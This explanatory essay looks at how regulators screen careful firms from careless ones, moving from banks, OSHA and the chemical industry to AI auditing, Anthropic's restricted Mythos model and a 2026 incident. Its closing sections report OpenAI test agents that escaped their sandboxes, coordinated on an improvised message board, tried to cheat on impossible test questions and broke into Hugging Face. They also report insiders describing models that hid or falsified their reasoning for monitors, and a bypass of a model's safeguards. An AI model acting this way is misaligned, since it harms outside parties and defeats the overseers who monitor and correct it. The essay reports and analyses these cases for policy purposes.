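Researchers could measure under-reporting this precisely because loan defaults and trading losses are frequent, and because several banks often rate the same borrower. Even so, a single bank's record may reveal little. Suppose a bank rates 200 loans at a 0.06% chance of default, when the true figure is 0.53%, the average for the safest-rated German loans. The chance that none of them defaults in a given year is still 35%. The pattern became clear only when Behn and colleagues pooled data from 45 banks.

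Rare catastrophes offer far less evidence. Suppose an AI developer puts the chance that its model will cause a disaster at one in 1,000 a year, and the true chance is one in 100. The probability of ten years without a disaster would be about 99% at the developer's estimate and about 90% at the true rate, so officials would learn almost nothing about the estimate's accuracy from a decade of safety. If the disaster did happen, a penalty for the bad forecast would come too late to prevent it.

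AI developers are also harder to compare, because each mostly tests its own models with its own methods. Officials could get some of the comparisons that bank supervisors have by asking several teams to assess the same model separately. They could also ask developers to forecast common failures, such as how often users will get past a safeguard in the next month, and then check the forecasts against the actual counts. This would reveal whether a developer is regularly too optimistic, although one that forecasts common failures well might not forecast rare ones well.

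A floor does not require frequent losses or several estimates of the same risk. AI regulators could require the same minimum security and testing for every model above a certain size, whatever the developer's own assessment. They would have to choose that minimum without the long record of defaults that bank regulators have, and meeting it would cost a developer as much for a safe model as for a dangerous one.

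## Workplace and chemical safety: voluntary programs meant to attract careful firms

Supervisors cannot reliably tell safe banks from dangerous ones, so a capital floor costs both the same. Some regulators try to get firms to reveal whether they are careful by offering a voluntary program that only careful firms gain from joining, an approach economists call screening.

### When a program separates firms

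A voluntary program separates careful firms from careless ones only if, for a careful firm, membership is worth more than it costs and, for a careless firm, it is worth less. Suppose a safety agency stops routine inspections at factories that join. The exemption is worth $100,000 a year to a careful factory and $150,000 to a careless one, where inspectors would find more violations. To join, a factory must show the agency that few of its workers get hurt. The careful factory spends $40,000 a year to qualify, while the careless one would have to spend $250,000 on equipment and training.

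| | Careful factory | Careless factory |
|---|---|---|
| Value of membership | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of joining if the agency checks | $40,000 | $250,000 |
| Gain from joining | $60,000 | −$100,000 |
| Cost of joining if factories assess themselves | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Gain from joining | $90,000 | $140,000 |

If the agency checks each factory's safety practices, only the careful factory joins, and inspectors can spend their time elsewhere. If the agency accepts a form that each factory fills in itself, both join, and the careless factory gains more from being inspected less. A program that relies on these forms can therefore attract firms that are worse than average, which the agency then stops inspecting.

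Too large a reward can cause the same problem. If membership were worth $300,000, the careless factory would pay $250,000 to get in. That is good if the factory spends the money on becoming safer, but bad if it spends it on consultants who tidy the site before the visit.

### Menus and reduced penalties

An agency can also let firms choose between two sets of rules. In the 1980s and 1990s, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out such "menus of contracts" for regulated companies whose true costs officials cannot see. An efficient company picks a fixed payment, because it keeps whatever it saves, and an inefficient one picks a contract that reimburses most of its costs. The regulator learns which companies are efficient but has to let them keep some extra profit.

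A safety agency could offer firms a similar choice. A firm that chooses the first option has no routine inspections but pays $2 million for a serious violation. A firm that chooses the second spends $50,000 a year on inspections and pays $200,000 for a serious violation. A careful firm with a 1% yearly chance of a serious violation expects to pay $20,000 a year under the first option and $52,000 under the second, so it chooses the first. A careless firm with a 10% chance expects to pay $200,000 under the first and $70,000 under the second, so it chooses the second. This works only if the agency finds out about violations at firms it no longer routinely inspects.

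Lower penalties can encourage firms to report their own violations. Suppose the fine for a violation is $100,000 and inspectors catch one violator in ten, so a violator expects to pay $10,000 on average. If the agency fines firms slightly less than $10,000 when they confess, they have a reason to do so, and breaking the law costs them almost as much as before. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages. The agency saves the cost of finding these violators, and the violators pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine. The EPA's capped fines for overdue chemical studies worked on a similar principle.

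### OSHA's exemption from routine inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) started its Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982. Worksites that join are exempt from routine inspections, though OSHA still investigates deaths, serious injuries and complaints. To join, a site needs a safety system that has been running for at least a year and injury rates below its industry's average. Three to five people spend about four days checking each applicant, and OSHA reviews top-rated "Star" sites every three to five years.

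These rules should deter dangerous sites from joining. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how OSHA applied them. It found that 32 workers died at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA let 17 of these sites remain members until their next scheduled review, including one where three workers had died in separate incidents. Another site kept its Star status after OSHA found ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious.

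The deaths alone do not show that the members were unusually dangerous. By a rough calculation from GAO's figures, member sites had about one death per 100,000 workers a year, compared with about five nationally. But the national figure includes very dangerous jobs, such as logging and fishing.

A bigger weakness was that OSHA did not properly check injury rates, its main evidence that a site was safe. In 2007, 12% of members had a three-year injury rate above their industry's average. One reported 10 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers, against an industry average of 2.4. GAO compared the rates sites reported with those OSHA noted on its visits and found discrepancies at 35% of the sampled sites with data. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. In almost 80% of cases, OSHA's regional offices had not obtained the approval they needed to see workers' medical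 records. Some employees told GAO that managers used the program's requirements to pressure workers not to report injuries, which lowers a site's rate more cheaply than preventing injuries does.

OSHA was also trying to expand the program. It gave its regional offices yearly targets for new members, and the number of sites rose from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. In 2008 it made the injury requirement easier to meet by letting a site compare its latest rate with any of its industry's last three yearly averages.

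OSHA defended the program by citing members' injury rates, which were about 50% below their industries' averages. But a low rate is a condition of entry, so this does not show that membership makes a site safer, and OSHA had not compared members with similar sites outside the program. A screening program can be useful without making sites safer if it correctly identifies those that need less inspection, but the agency must verify injury rates and remove sites that no longer qualify. *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009) ordered OSHA's regional offices to make changes in response to GAO's findings.

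### Responsible Care and the companies that joined

The US chemical industry created its own program, Responsible Care, in 1989. Public opinion of chemical companies had fallen sharply, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required all its members to take part. They had to adopt more than 100 management practices but could set their own pollution targets. Each year they sent the association a self-assessment of their progress, which at first nobody outside the company had to check. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

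King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the program with data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 companies took part in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the amount they expected from a facility of that size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join Responsible Care, as were large and well-known ones. This fits the example of the two factories, because a dirty company has more to gain from looking responsible. King and Lenox note that members may instead have reported their emissions more accurately and so appeared dirtier. They found no sign that the program made its members improve faster. In their simplest comparison, members cut pollution more slowly than other companies, but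 the difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies. By the time of the study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the program's requirements.

Companies chose whether to join the association, so members and nonmembers may have differed in ways that affected their pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the program's effect from companies' own reasons for joining, they used outside influences on membership. For example, a company might join partly because its New Jersey plant is under local pressure to clean up. Its Louisiana plant would then also belong to the program, but the pressure in New Jersey should not directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes.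 They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, equal to about four years of the industry's average progress.

The size of that increase is uncertain. An earlier version by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger covered fewer plants and found no overall change in pollution relative to plant size; only some of the calculations showed increases, of 7% to 9%. But none of these studies found that the early program reduced members' pollution on average.

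In 2005 Responsible Care began requiring outside certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared members with similar nonmembers before and after the change, using 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010, and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. King has since become more favorable. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he cites evidence that members are now more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. He also reports that the program raised chemical companies' stock prices by easing public concern, a benefit members would get whether or not they had become cleaner.

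### Do firms that confess improve?

Under its Audit Policy, the EPA reduces fines for firms that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. Qualifying is more burdensome than signing a code of conduct, because a firm has to look for violations and then admit to breaking the law.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to monitoring themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators inspected them less. In their 2008 working paper on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, however, disclosure was useful evidence only alongside a facility's compliance history. Facilities with clean records had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution after they joined the voluntary program, and regulators eased their scrutiny. Among facilities with poor records,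 neither performance nor regulators' scrutiny changed significantly.

Firms that reported their own violations might have improved anyway. This matters if the EPA wants to know whether its policy caused the improvement, but much less if it is deciding where to send inspectors.

Firms can still choose which violations to disclose, and those they disclose tend to be less serious than the ones inspectors find and more often involve paperwork. A firm could earn trust by reporting a late form while keeping quiet about a leak. Full immunity for self-reported violations also seems to go too far. A research brief from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship (2013) describes a study of manufacturers in which reduced penalties for self-reporting lowered pollution, while policies that granted immunity generally raised it. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning suggests that immunity removes the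 deterrent against any violation a firm plans to report.

### When a test deters bad products

A test can also screen firms if they have to pay for it and know more than the regulator about their chances of passing. The FDA's drug trials work partly this way. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) consider a company that knows its drug does not work. A trial would cost the company $10 million, and the drug would have a 5% chance of being approved.

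| Profit if approved | Chance that a bad product passes | Expected gain after paying for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | −$5 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | $40 million |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | −$5 million |

The same 5% error rate deters the company when the prize is small and attracts it when the prize is large. With a prize of $1 billion, the chance of passing is worth $50 million, five times the cost of the trial. The test deters makers of bad products only if

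false-pass rate < cost of the test ÷ profit from approval,

which here means below 1%. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every good one, and the trial approves 80% of good drugs. If every company applies, about 56% of the approved drugs will be useless.

Retakes make bluffing more attractive. A company that could repeat the trial until it passed would need 20 attempts on average, so it would expect to spend $200 million and keep $800 million.

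A stricter test deters more bluffers but also rejects more good products, so *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) treats the regulator's choice of threshold as a balance between the two errors. Another option is to make companies pay when they fail. If the company in the second row of the table also forfeited a deposit of slightly more than $42 million when it failed, bluffing would no longer be profitable. The maker of a good drug, with its 80% chance of passing, would still expect to gain more than $780 million.

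Bates and colleagues propose a more flexible scheme in which the company chooses from a menu of licenses. Each license caps the company's profit at an amount f(Z) that depends on the trial evidence, Z. For every product that does not meet the standard, the average payoff must satisfy

E[f(Z)] ≤ C,

where C is the cost of the trial. A company that knows its product is bad cannot expect to profit from any license on the menu, however cleverly it chooses.

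The scheme assumes that a company knows whether its product is good. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) assumes only that the company has a private belief about this, so its willingness to pay for a trial reveals something about that belief. In the first row of the table, the company needs at least a 10% chance of approval to break even. If a good drug passes 80% of the time, a company that pays for a trial must think its drug has at least a 7% chance of working. Its willingness to pay is therefore weak evidence of quality, and would be weaker if the prize were larger.

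AI safety tests fit this model badly when they are cheap compared with the profits from release. If a test costs $1 million and releasing an AI system earns $1 billion, the false-pass rate has to be below 0.1% to deter developers of unsafe systems from taking the test. A regulator would struggle even to measure a rate that low for a danger such as helping someone build a weapon.

### A condition for AI rules

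Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply this approach to AI companies whose models a regulator can test but not open up. They find that for a regulator to design licenses that make every noncompliant company stay out and every compliant one want to enter, the set of test-result patterns that break the rule must be closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (any random mixture of two patterns that break the rule also breaks it).

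A company can sometimes pass a rule with two requirements by combining two models that each fail it. For example, a rule might require a model to answer more than 80% of questions correctly in English and more than 80% in Spanish. A model that scores 95% in English and 70% in Spanish fails, as does one that scores 70% in English and 95% in Spanish. But if the company sends each question to one of the two at random, the combined system will score 82.5% in both languages and pass, without any improvement to either model.

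The regulator could forbid such mixtures, but a model that really does score 82.5% in both languages produces the same results, so the regulator would have to exclude it too. Singh and colleagues say checklists usually have this flaw, even when each item would work well by itself. Setting a minimum for the average of the two scores avoids the flaw, because mixing two models below the minimum never produces an average above it. The drawback is that a very good English score can then make up for a poor Spanish one.

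In one experiment, Singh and colleagues tested two image models that told land birds from water birds. The first often relied on the photograph's background instead of the bird, and the second had been trained to avoid this. Each model had an entry fee of 15 and a possible reward of up to 250, depending on its test results. The second model's reward reached the maximum, while the first model's reward did not cover the fee.

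That result is encouraging for faults that show up often in tests. The method offers less protection against a rare catastrophe that doesn't appear in the sample, or against a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. It also depends on companies staying out of the market when they expect to lose money, which an overconfident developer might not do.

### Outside auditors and licensed verifiers

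Audits could reveal what a test of the finished model misses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts examine developers' security, internal use of AI and safety decisions as well as their models. The paper describes four levels of audit. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors more private information and covers the whole company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out the top two levels. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

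If developers chose their own audit level, their choices could help show which of them have something to hide, because those developers have more to lose from a deeper audit. Developers would still need a reason to volunteer. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI who founded the auditing institute AVERI, told Fortune (2026) that large businesses might demand audits before buying AI models.

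Several American proposals would have the government license private companies, called independent verification organizations, to check developers. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the idea, describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants, licensed verifiers compete to check whether AI systems achieve them, and developers opt in to gain public trust and legal clarity. Another Fathom article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* in the Washington Examiner, compares this to crash-testing the product rather than auditing whether the company kept its promises.

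Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) describes how far the idea had got by August 2026:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal officials.
- California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. It failed.
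- Connecticut passed a law that creates a pilot with up to five verifiers. Certification would help a developer in court but not protect it completely.
- Virginia ordered a study.

The federal bill would compel the largest developers to take part, so it would not rely on careful ones to volunteer. California's protection from lawsuits would have been most valuable to developers that expected to cause harm, so a lenient verifier could have made the program attractive to them.

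### Who should choose the verifier?

The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers. If a strict verifier would fail a developer's model and a lenient one would pass it, the developer will hire the lenient one, and the strict one will lose business or relax its standards. A careless developer could then join the program as easily as the factory that filled in its own form.

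Supporters reply that verifiers need a good reputation and a license, and could lose both by passing dangerous models. The threat of losing them works better if someone regularly discovers verifiers' mistakes, which is unlikely when the danger is a rare disaster.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. A separate body would check the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. They also want urgent research into ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A simple option is for the government to assign the auditor and collect the fee.

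The nuclear industry provides some evidence that private oversight can work when a regulator backs it. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects US nuclear plants. The institute twice shared its assessment of a plant with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Members therefore had a reason to take the institute's criticism seriously, though the institute also had far fewer members than there are chemical companies.

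### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a developer, so they would have a reason to investigate thoroughly and charge careless developers more. Insurers could also hire the auditors, who would then have little to gain from pleasing the developer.

But insurers have the same information problem as regulators. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. A law requiring insurance would probably also have to give insurers access to developers' private evidence.

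Even a well-informed insurer would care only about the losses it had to cover. Suppose a safety measure would reduce the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1% to 0.1%, cutting society's expected loss by $4.5 billion a year. If the policy paid out at most $5 billion, the insurer's expected loss would fall by only $45 million a year, so it would have no reason to offer a larger discount. A developer that cared only about its premium would reject the measure if it cost more than $45 million a year, even if the cost were far below the benefit to society.

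## Claude Mythos and other restricted models: claims of danger that outsiders can only partly check

In April 2026, Anthropic said it would not sell its newest model to the public because the model was too good at hacking. Licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance for AI were still mostly proposals, and outsiders had to judge the claim from what Anthropic published and a few tests of their own. OpenAI had faced similar doubts in 2019 over a far weaker model.

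### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text fairly convincingly. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it released only the smallest of four versions. It published the others in May, August and November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the time between releases let OpenAI study risks and benefits as model size increased.

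Critics suspected a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The delay also gained little time. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part that year, and one announced that he would publish his copy.

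When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far but could not know about every threat. Jack Clark, then its policy director, defended the exercise by arguing that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one.

Nobody could test OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 in advance, because it was a forecast of what other people might do with the model. Anthropic's 2026 claim was about what its model could already do, so outsiders can test it if they have access.

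### What Anthropic claimed, showed and withheld

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. It offered up to $100 million of free use and said it was discussing the model with US officials. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber on similar grounds.

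Some of the strongest published evidence came from giving two models the same task. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had each model try to exploit flaws that Mozilla had already repaired in its Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits. The test version of Firefox lacked some of the browser's defenses, so not all of these exploits would have worked against an ordinary user.

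Anthropic withheld most of the rest because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a skeptic who found it suspicious that Anthropic was describing a powerful model that others could not evaluate. The same difficulty arose again in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in encryption without giving details.

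As a partial substitute, Anthropic published a hash of each withheld report, a short string of characters computed from the document. Nobody can reconstruct a report from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that exact document when it posted the original. Until then, the hash proves nothing about the contents, and Carlini and colleagues note that the file could be empty. The list of hashes is rather like a register of drug trials, because outsiders can see when a promised report is missing or withdrawn.

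Anthropic also keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded some of the first figures, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
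| Flaws that Anthropic knew they had patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws and judged 94.2% of them real. But 63% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers had not gone through this review.

Many of the flaws were less serious than Claude had estimated. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Agreement was lower in larger samples. A May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for 62.4%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the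 maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws but its detailed list showed only 202. His employer sells vulnerability data, so he is not a neutral critic, but anyone can check his figures against the public list.

The security expert Bruce Schneier found the small number of patches suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project a fantastic public relations move and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic had already explained in the May update he was commenting on that maintainers, many of them volunteers, could not keep up, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. That explanation is plausible, and it makes the number of patches a poor measure of how many flaws are real.

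### What outside reviewers could and could not see

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated company network it had built, which takes 32 steps to take over, or about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

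The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones because it had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. But the tests may have understated its ability, because Mythos was still making progress when it reached the test's computing limit.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, relied on public evidence instead. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds exploits, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a major advance at this. Some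 scores came from the developers' own reports, so the index was not fully independent of Anthropic.

Epoch AI also found that an early version of Mythos was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received was much better. Some people who thought Anthropic was exaggerating had relied on results from the early version. Officials could make the same mistake if a developer gives them one version to test and releases another.

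Measuring the ability to find flaws was harder, because Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark that could still distinguish between the best models. Instead, it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organizations had published, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic was also paying for much more searching. If an older model finds one flaw for every $1,000 of use, raising the budget from $10,000 to $35,000 increases the number of flaws found by 250% without any improvement in the model.

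Other evidence suggested that older models were already good at finding software flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos examined it and found one real vulnerability, a minor one. The security startup Aisle said that small public models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a known flaw is probably easier than finding it. Epoch AI judged that Mythos's main advantages here were fewer false alarms and better estimates of which flaws mattered.

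A fairer comparison would give Mythos and an older model the same budget and the same code. Most researchers could not run that comparison because they had no access to Mythos.

The outside evidence is strongest for Mythos's ability to build exploits, which worried Anthropic most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability was a primary reason for restricting the model. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He may be right, but that would not refute the claim about building exploits.

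### A model of the same class goes on sale

On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of a model like Mythos. Eighteen days later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public for less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Separate AI systems screen Fable 5's incoming requests for hacking, biology and chemistry and pass those requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Project Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards.

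The quick release is weak evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The company had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, and those safeguards were meant to keep the hacking ability from the public.

Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using either new model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new safeguard against the technique.

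Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same flaws. Aisle had used much the same argument in the spring to question Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Anthropic had reason to stress the danger while it was restricting a model and to play it down while it was trying to get one back on sale. Its claims about Mythos and about the bypass may both be true, since they concern different tasks. The June claim about the bypass was easier to check, because Anthropic named the public models it had tested and the government had Amazon's report.

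### What a developer gains and loses by warning

| Possible effect of a warning | What happened with Mythos |
|---|---|
| Attention | Newspapers repeated Anthropic's claims, in Schneier's view uncritically |
| Investment | Anthropic sold shares to the public later in 2026, but how much the warning helped is unknown |
| Rules that burden rivals | Anthropic called for strong regulation of all frontier developers |
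| Lost sales | Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations at first, and its successors were offline for almost three weeks |
| Scrutiny | US officials imposed export controls and tested the safeguards |
| Liability | A victim who sues could use the warning to show that Anthropic knew of the danger |

Giving up sales is normally a good sign that a company is sincere, but Anthropic may have given up less than it seems. It limited subscribers' use of Fable 5 at launch partly because it was short of computing capacity, and a company that can't serve every customer loses less by turning some away.

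Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling shelters for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. The $100 million was free use that Anthropic was giving away, though it planned to charge partners afterwards. Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. OpenAI restricted a similar model that spring, so his accusation could apply to OpenAI as well.

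### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic more broadly of pursuing regulatory capture and being mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the post, according to Fortune (2026).

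The most persuasive version of this charge does not require anyone at Anthropic to lie. Its staff may fully believe the warning, which makes them better advocates. A company with large safety and legal teams can afford licensing and compulsory testing more easily than a small competitor, so rules based on its warnings raise its rivals' costs. Companies that let anyone download their models might be unable to comply at all, since they cannot recall the copies. Officials who can't see the evidence must rely largely on the company to tell them how large the danger is, and the safeguards they know best will be the ones it already uses. The company also chooses who receives the model that can repair the world's software.

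Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long rebuttal of what he called inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policies. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, also defended the company while acknowledging that his firm had invested in it (Fortune (2025)).

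Some state laws define frontier developers partly by computing power and revenue, so the burden falls mainly on Anthropic and its largest competitors. This answers the charge better than the fact that Anthropic wants the same rules for every frontier developer, which is not a full answer because the same rule can cost a small firm proportionally more. One of those large competitors, OpenAI, has also called for stricter law. The government's intervention in June also counts against the charge because it took Anthropic's own best models off the market, although a company can seek regulation and misjudge what it will get.

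Whatever Anthropic's motives, officials could accept the evidence about exploits and still reject a licensing scheme, just as the FDA accepted that Suboxone was dangerous to children but rejected the packaging rule Reckitt proposed.

### What employees said about unreleased models

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported unofficial warnings from more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources told Axios that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees were arguing about whether to keep future models inside the companies and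 whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

The large number of sources is good evidence that the debate was happening and that some insiders were seriously worried, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous the models were. Mills does not say how many of the sources had seen the tests firsthand, and some worked outside the companies. If twenty of them had heard about the same test from the same colleague, their agreement would add little to that colleague's account. Worried employees are also more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show how common the fear was.

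Anonymity also makes motives hard to judge. An employee who owns company shares has a financial reason not to call the company's next product unsafe to sell, so a warning from that employee would be more believable. But a story about models too powerful to release can also impress investors. Readers cannot tell which consideration applies to an anonymous source, and they cannot question that source under oath, as lawyers questioned tobacco scientists.

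Officials could still use the testimony to decide what to ask for. The sources described specific behavior in internal tests, so a regulator with the power to demand documents could request the results, the transcripts and any written objections from staff. It could also rerun the tests itself.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It added that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", because the company uses the model itself. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed that employees were afraid.

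Some of the people Mills interviewed would keep the most capable models inside the companies and let outsiders use them only through products for particular fields. This would make misuse by customers harder, but it would also remove much of the evidence outsiders used to check the claims about Mythos, including partners' reports and independent benchmark results. Officials would then need their own access to the models, because fewer people outside the companies could tell them if a developer was wrong.

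## The Hugging Face break-in and the reporting duty in state AI laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Since January, a California law had required AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but state officials decided that the break-in did not qualify. The public heard about it because Hugging Face caught the intrusion and OpenAI then admitted that the agents were its own.

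### From the first signs to disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet, but the agents got out. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged information on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were stuck on impossible test questions and looking for a way to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release.

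| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | Staff traced a security alert to the hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | After agents had overloaded an internal server, OpenAI opened a security incident and cut off their access |
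| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face and took passwords and a limited amount of internal data |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, linked it to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role |

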